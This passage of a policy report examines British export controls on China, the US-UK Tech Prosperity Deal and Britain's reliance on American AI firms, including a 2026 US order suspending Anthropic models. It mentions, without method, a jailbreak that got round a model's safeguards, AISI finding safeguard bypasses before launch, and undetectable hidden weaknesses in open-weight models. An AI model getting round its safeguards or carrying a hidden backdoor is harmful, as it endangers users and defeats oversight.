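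Arm's Neoverse V chip designs needed a British export licence well before the additions of April 2024. Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba* reports that they came under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Arm would have had to tell the Export Control Joint Unit who the customer was and what the designs were for, and officials would have considered whether the designs might reach the Chinese military. Neoverse V also exceeded a US performance limit, and the US government had tightened its policy towards China two months earlier. Arm needed licences from both governments, so either could have stopped the sale to Alibaba.

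The reports describe Arm's own judgement and mention no formal refusal. Refusal statistics leave out sales that a company gives up without being formally refused, so they understate the effect of the controls.

Export controls seem to have cost Arm little so far. In its filing for the year to March 2025, Arm told investors that licences for China were hard to predict because governments had no fixed deadline for replying, but that it had sold Chinese customers less powerful designs instead and had suffered no material loss. China's share of its revenue fell from 25% to 19% in two years, but its Chinese revenue rose by 7% in the second year, so export controls do not obviously explain the decline. A year later Arm still could not sell its most powerful processor designs in China and again reported no material effect. The longer-term danger, which Arm also mentions, is that Chinese companies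 will develop their own technology or turn to its competitors.

### Takeovers and research

A Chinese company can also obtain British technology by buying the company that owns it or by licensing it. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block or undo either kind of deal if it threatens national security. It also requires buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, to notify the government in advance.

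Ministers first used the Act to block a deal in July 2022. The University of Manchester had agreed to license vision-sensing technology, which lets a camera chip process images itself, to a company in Beijing. Ministers thought the technology might help China build military capabilities. The decision was a warning to universities that license their inventions, because it showed that ministers could use the Act to block more than company takeovers.

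In November 2022, ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a factory in South Wales that it had taken over the year before. The factory made fairly simple chips, but the government was worried about more advanced work that might resume there and about Nexperia's access to the expertise of other chip companies nearby. Nexperia later sold the factory to Vishay, an American company.

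Export controls also affect universities. Research that stays in Britain generally falls outside them, but a licence may be needed when a visiting student emails results to China or takes material home. In its *Research security update* (2024), the University of Manchester told affected staff to seek clearance for current and future projects and to reassess existing work against the April 2024 list.

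The government also vets many foreign researchers and students before they arrive. Those from China and most other countries outside a group of close partners need a certificate to study or work in certain sensitive subjects. In 2025 officials approved 28,370 applications and turned down 1,343, about one in 22. They refused about 7% of researchers and 4% of students. The published totals do not separate Chinese applicants from others, so they cannot show how much Chinese research these checks prevent.

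### When Washington loosened its rules

American policy became less consistent in 2025. In April the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for that market. It changed its mind in July, and in August Trump confirmed that the US government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case, an approach closer to Britain's.

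In another reversal, the Commerce Department suspended its "50% rule" for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of trade talks with Beijing, according to the trade lawyers Mannino and Perry. The rule had, on 29 September, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses in which they owned at least half. A British exporter of goods covered by American rules might have started checking who owned its Chinese customers and then found six weeks later that the new rule no longer applied.

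There is no public sign that Washington consulted Britain on these changes, and Britain does not seem to have followed them. China was still on Britain's military end-use list in May 2026. British officials refused 110 standard licences for all destinations in the first quarter of that year, compared with a quarterly average of 79 since 2008. But Britain had few controls on AI chips to loosen, because it had never copied the American limits and Nvidia does not need British permission to ship chips to China.

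A British government review of the country's own export controls in the summer of 2025 concluded that the system dealt effectively with new technologies, and the National Security Council agreed that it needed closer coordination with other countries and better guidance for exporters. British officials had also discussed export controls with China's commerce ministry in Beijing that May, including matters that concerned British companies. Britain can therefore raise its exporters' problems with China directly, though it cannot negotiate away an American rule.

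### What alignment gains and costs

The security argument for aligning with the United States is strong when a Chinese buyer could otherwise get the same equipment from another ally. Wolf argued that controls work best when allied governments keep them coordinated and up to date. If Britain bans exports of a microscope that Japan or Germany will sell, it loses the sale and does little to restrict China. Alignment can also help British firms and laboratories obtain American technology, as with the exemption of September 2024.

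British companies face delays and lose orders because of these controls. Officials processed only about half of standard licence applications within the 20-working-day target in 2025, and they warn that military end-use cases can take longer than those on the control lists. A small equipment maker may find it harder to wait than Arm, which has other products to offer. Nobody has published a reliable total for the lost sales, so it is difficult to say whether the security benefit outweighs the harm to business.

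The sharper complaint is that the United States sets the terms. By early 2026 an American company could apply to sell powerful AI chips to China under a relaxed US policy, while Arm was still telling investors that it could not sell its best processor designs there. The products are different, and both governments may have good reasons to keep Arm's designs back. But Britain would be in a weak position if it refused Chinese customers to stay in line with the United States, and Washington then let American companies sell them something more powerful. That risk favours the approach Britain took in April 2024, when it chose specific technologies to control alongside several allies, over a promise to match future US policy.

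## The Tech Prosperity Deal and dependence on American AI firms

What Britain can get from the United States in AI depends on agreements with Washington and the plans of American companies. The main agreement is the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and Trump signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's second state visit.

### What the two governments agreed

The AI part of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* is mostly a list of joint projects. The two governments intend their science agencies to run joint research programmes on subjects such as biotechnology, cancer and fusion energy, and to allocate time on public computers for the work. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space missions. Some of this was already under way. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the lobby group BritishAmerican Business,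 notes that the main research funders had signed a cooperation agreement in 2023.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to work out good practice for measuring and testing models, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. They too had an earlier agreement, from April 2024.

The clauses on policy and exports matter more for Britain's independence. Both governments intend to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought this could shape British law for years. The governments also intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" from both countries, though America has far more of these to sell. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity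 Deal with United Kingdom* that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

The Tech Prosperity Deal is a memorandum that is not legally binding and commits no money. Either side can leave on an agreed date or, if they cannot agree on one, after 180 days. The memorandum was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement of May 2025, so Washington could delay cooperation on AI over a dispute about food or tax.

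The Tech Prosperity Deal never mentions China. It names Russia, whose nuclear fuel both countries want to stop using, and the phrase "strategic competitors" appears only in the nuclear section. The drafters probably had China in mind when they wrote about research security, where the two countries promise to lead allies towards equally strict practices, and about shaping world standards for 6G mobile networks. The trade agreement came closer to addressing China, because in it the two governments said they would cooperate on export controls and coordinate against the "non-market policies" of third countries, a common diplomatic term for Chinese subsidies. The technology deal therefore does not oblige Britain to restrict anything involving China, but it depends on a trade deal that leans towards such restrictions.

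### What the companies promised

American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. These pledges are business plans that are not in the memorandum and bind neither government. Nvidia said it and its partners would install 120,000 of its chips in Britain.

OpenAI joined Nvidia and the British company Nscale in a data-centre project called Stargate UK, which was to start with up to 8,000 chips and might have grown to 31,000. OpenAI retreated from the project in April 2026. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, treats the abandoned pledges and public opposition to new data centres as reasons to doubt the deal's value. OpenAI's retreat need not mean that the other investments will fail, since Microsoft alone had promised about 70% of the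 money pledged. But ministers had presented the total as a benefit of the state visit, and they could not make any company spend it.

### The suspension and the Digital Services Tax

The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, less than three months after signing it. IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* describes American complaints about slow progress on trade, about the Digital Services Tax, and about the Online Safety Act, which requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content. Kirkwood also lists British rules on American farm products among the complaints. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides still could not agree on the tax or online safety.

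*US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a paper from the London security institute BISI, took the suspension as evidence of unequal dependence. It argues that Britain wanted the deal to show it was still attractive after Brexit, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many and could use the case to warn France, Italy and Spain about their own digital taxes.

The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million in digital revenue worldwide, of which more than £25 million comes from British users. American officials have argued since Trump's first term that it discriminates against companies such as Google and Amazon. The law does not mention nationality, but most of the firms above its thresholds are American. The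 British government defends the tax by arguing that these companies make money from people in Britain and declare much of the profit elsewhere.

Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes. When he revived the threat in June 2026, business groups warned that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*). Most of the companies that tariffs would hurt do not pay the tax, so it is hard for a government to defend the tax on revenue alone.

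Before taking office, Andy Burnham had indicated that he would enforce technology rules more firmly and give up the "tech boosterism" of the Starmer years. But PoliticsHome reported in *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) that, days before he became prime minister, British diplomats were assuring Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms. In August the Trump administration said its tariff threat was "not a bluff", and Burnham's government signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites a Politico report that ministers would replace the tax only once a global solution was in place. Governments have been negotiating one for years without success, so that position could keep the tax in place for a long time.

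In a letter of 21 September, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaigners asked Burnham to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. By late October, Kirkwood still considered the technology deal only partly revived.

### Chips, cloud, models and contracts

Britain depends on American suppliers at several layers, and it could lose some of them much faster than others.

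Nvidia's planned 120,000 chips indicate the scale of the first layer. The government's £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware includes up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chip, which ministers hope British start-ups will supply. If Washington stopped new deliveries, chips already in Britain would keep working, so the damage would build over a few years.

The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40% of the British market for basic rented cloud computing. Moving to another provider is slow and expensive. A specialist interviewed by IT Pro warned that the deal would give Britain computing capacity but could tie its businesses further to American chips, cloud services and tools.

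Public bodies also have long contracts. NHS England's agreement with Palantir, an American data company, is worth up to £330 million over seven years. It covers a data platform rather than a frontier model, but hospitals that organise their work around the platform would find it hard to leave.

*A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders of American companies also pose a political risk. It cites Elon Musk, who boasted that he could bring down Ukraine's front line by cutting its army off from his Starlink satellites. Microsoft and Amazon have stronger commercial reasons to keep supplying British customers, because a cut-off would damage their business everywhere, but they would still have to obey an order from the US government.

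The UK could lose access to AI models most quickly, because users reach the strongest ones over the internet. No British-owned company offers an equivalent. In June 2026, a single letter was enough to cut off access to two of these models.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June and reserved Mythos 5, a version with weaker safeguards, for selected organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to ensure it complied, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

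The order came after officials learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the order's covering letter raised the danger of Chinese and Russian intelligence services using the models for cyber-attacks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the order to fears about China, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their discussions. Britain seems to have lost the models because of a dispute unrelated to its own conduct.

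Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for Britain alone (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of trusted organisations, all American. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

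British users therefore had Fable 5 for three days, then lost it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products kept working. American users lost Fable 5 too, so the immediate commercial harm was probably small. The last few days were worse for Britain's cyber defenders, because some American organisations had Mythos 5 back and the British defenders did not. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, worried more that further bans would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind.

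### AISI's access

In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister cited AISI's early testing of both models as evidence that Britain was "not a bystander", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not say whether AISI could still use the models after the order. It probably could not, since Anthropic had switched them off for all customers and no exception for foreign governments had been announced. AISI kept its earlier results but would have struggled to check the disputed jailbreak for itself. Chatham House argued that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

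In the same debate a peer said that AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released it regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister preferred to leave AI risks to each industry's regulators. A testing law would at least give AISI a right to see models before they went on sale in Britain, but a company could respond by offering them to British customers late, or not at all.

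AISI's access to American models worsened after the summer. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before launch, though comparable American bodies had access. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

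These refusals may matter more than the June order, because a ban that affects everybody creates pressure for its removal, while a company can leave out AISI without inconveniencing any customers. Companies do have a reason to cooperate with AISI, since experienced outside testers are scarce and Anthropic cited the institute's work when it defended Fable 5's safeguards. However, American testers can offer much the same.

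### The defence partnership

Burnham nevertheless moved closer to Washington. On 22 September he announced that the Ministry of Defence's £100 million Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce would work with the Pentagon's AI office on "trusted, interoperable" AI and autonomous systems. Koopman (2026), in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, lists deterrence and the protection of airspace, sea lanes and other infrastructure among its aims.

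The military case is straightforward because British forces expect to fight alongside American ones, and the two forces' systems need to exchange data. Koopman notes the objection that Britain would rely on American technology for increasingly sensitive work. Systems can exchange data without coming from the same supplier, so British firms could build some of them. But the partner with more money and better models is likely to set the specifications, which may make it harder for Britain to buy anything the Pentagon distrusts.

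### What Britain gives up for the investment

Supporters of the deal want it to go further. Lentini and Adam welcome the promised working group of ministers and the access to American research money, but complain that the terms are vague and set no targets. They also want the government to reconsider the Digital Services Tax. Their members would benefit, but so might British start-ups that need computing power sooner than the state can provide it.

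Kirkwood fears that Britain will give up its power to regulate in return for closer ties with unclear benefits. The Trade Justice Movement, a coalition of campaign groups, shares the concern. During the state visit, Nick Dearden of Global Justice Now said, in remarks carried by Common Dreams, "We don’t know what we have given away." The memorandum the governments published soon afterwards contained no promise to drop the tax or weaken any British law. Still, the suspension three months later partly vindicated him, because Washington then pressed the demands he had expected.

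American companies have been fairly open about what they want. Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, called for a digital trade agreement under which Britain would base fines on a company's domestic turnover, not its worldwide turnover. That would make most fines trivial for a company like Google. The Centre for European Reform (2025) thought London had already made concessions on technology rules to get its trade deal, citing its well-publicised decisions not to follow the EU. Ministers can answer that Britain chose light regulation of AI in 2023, under Sunak, before Trump returned to office. It is often impossible to tell a concession from a policy the government wanted anyway.

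### Sovereign AI

The June withdrawal strengthened calls for British alternatives. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited it as proof that the country needed more sovereign AI capability. Ministers have put £1.6 billion towards this, split between the hardware plan and a £500 million fund for British AI companies. Other advocates have called for £20 billion of public spending.

Proposals for a British model vary in ambition. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He declared his interest in the proposal. A model on that budget could not match Fable 5, but a council or hospital that wants to summarise documents may not need it to. BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK have joined a more ambitious project for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to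 RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. That model would be hard to call "frontier" without spending on the scale of the American laboratories, and it would presumably still run on American chips.

The government prefers leverage to self-sufficiency. The minister told peers that Britain should own technologies "that no one else can live without", and the fund has backed Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, two young AI companies. This is cheaper than copying every layer, but foreign buyers may acquire the successful companies, as happened with Arm and DeepMind. Ministers could now use the National Security and Investment Act to block some sales, if they were willing to upset investors. The strategy also would not have helped much in June, when Britain had nothing to withhold that Washington urgently needed.

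The UK could also spread its dependence across more partners. A week before the withdrawal, Peter Kyle, the business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU similar to the American deal (Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). European partners could share the cost of computing power, though the EU also lost access to Mythos in June.

### Chinese models as an alternative

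Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told MPs that China was "acting as the good guy" on AI because the United States was "totally against any regulation". She also said that British universities and businesses are heavily constrained to work with the Americans. Her contrast fairly described international diplomacy, but the June order showed that Washington will control models when it sees a security threat, even without an AI law. A government's support for regulation also does not guarantee that its companies' models are safe to use.

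RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they have been downloaded. It notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Lord Tarassenko told peers that Britain should not rely on Chinese models either, "for obvious reasons". He did not list the reasons, but the usual worries are hidden weaknesses, political censorship and code that an attacker could exploit.

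British engineers can reduce some of these risks by running a model on their own computers, cutting its connection to the internet and retraining it, but they cannot be sure of finding a deliberately hidden weakness. They would also depend on Chinese developers for the next version, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing one. An open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise, therefore makes more sense as a reserve for ordinary work than as the basis of defence or health systems. A company that had kept one ready in June could have carried on with a somewhat weaker model if it had the chips to run it.
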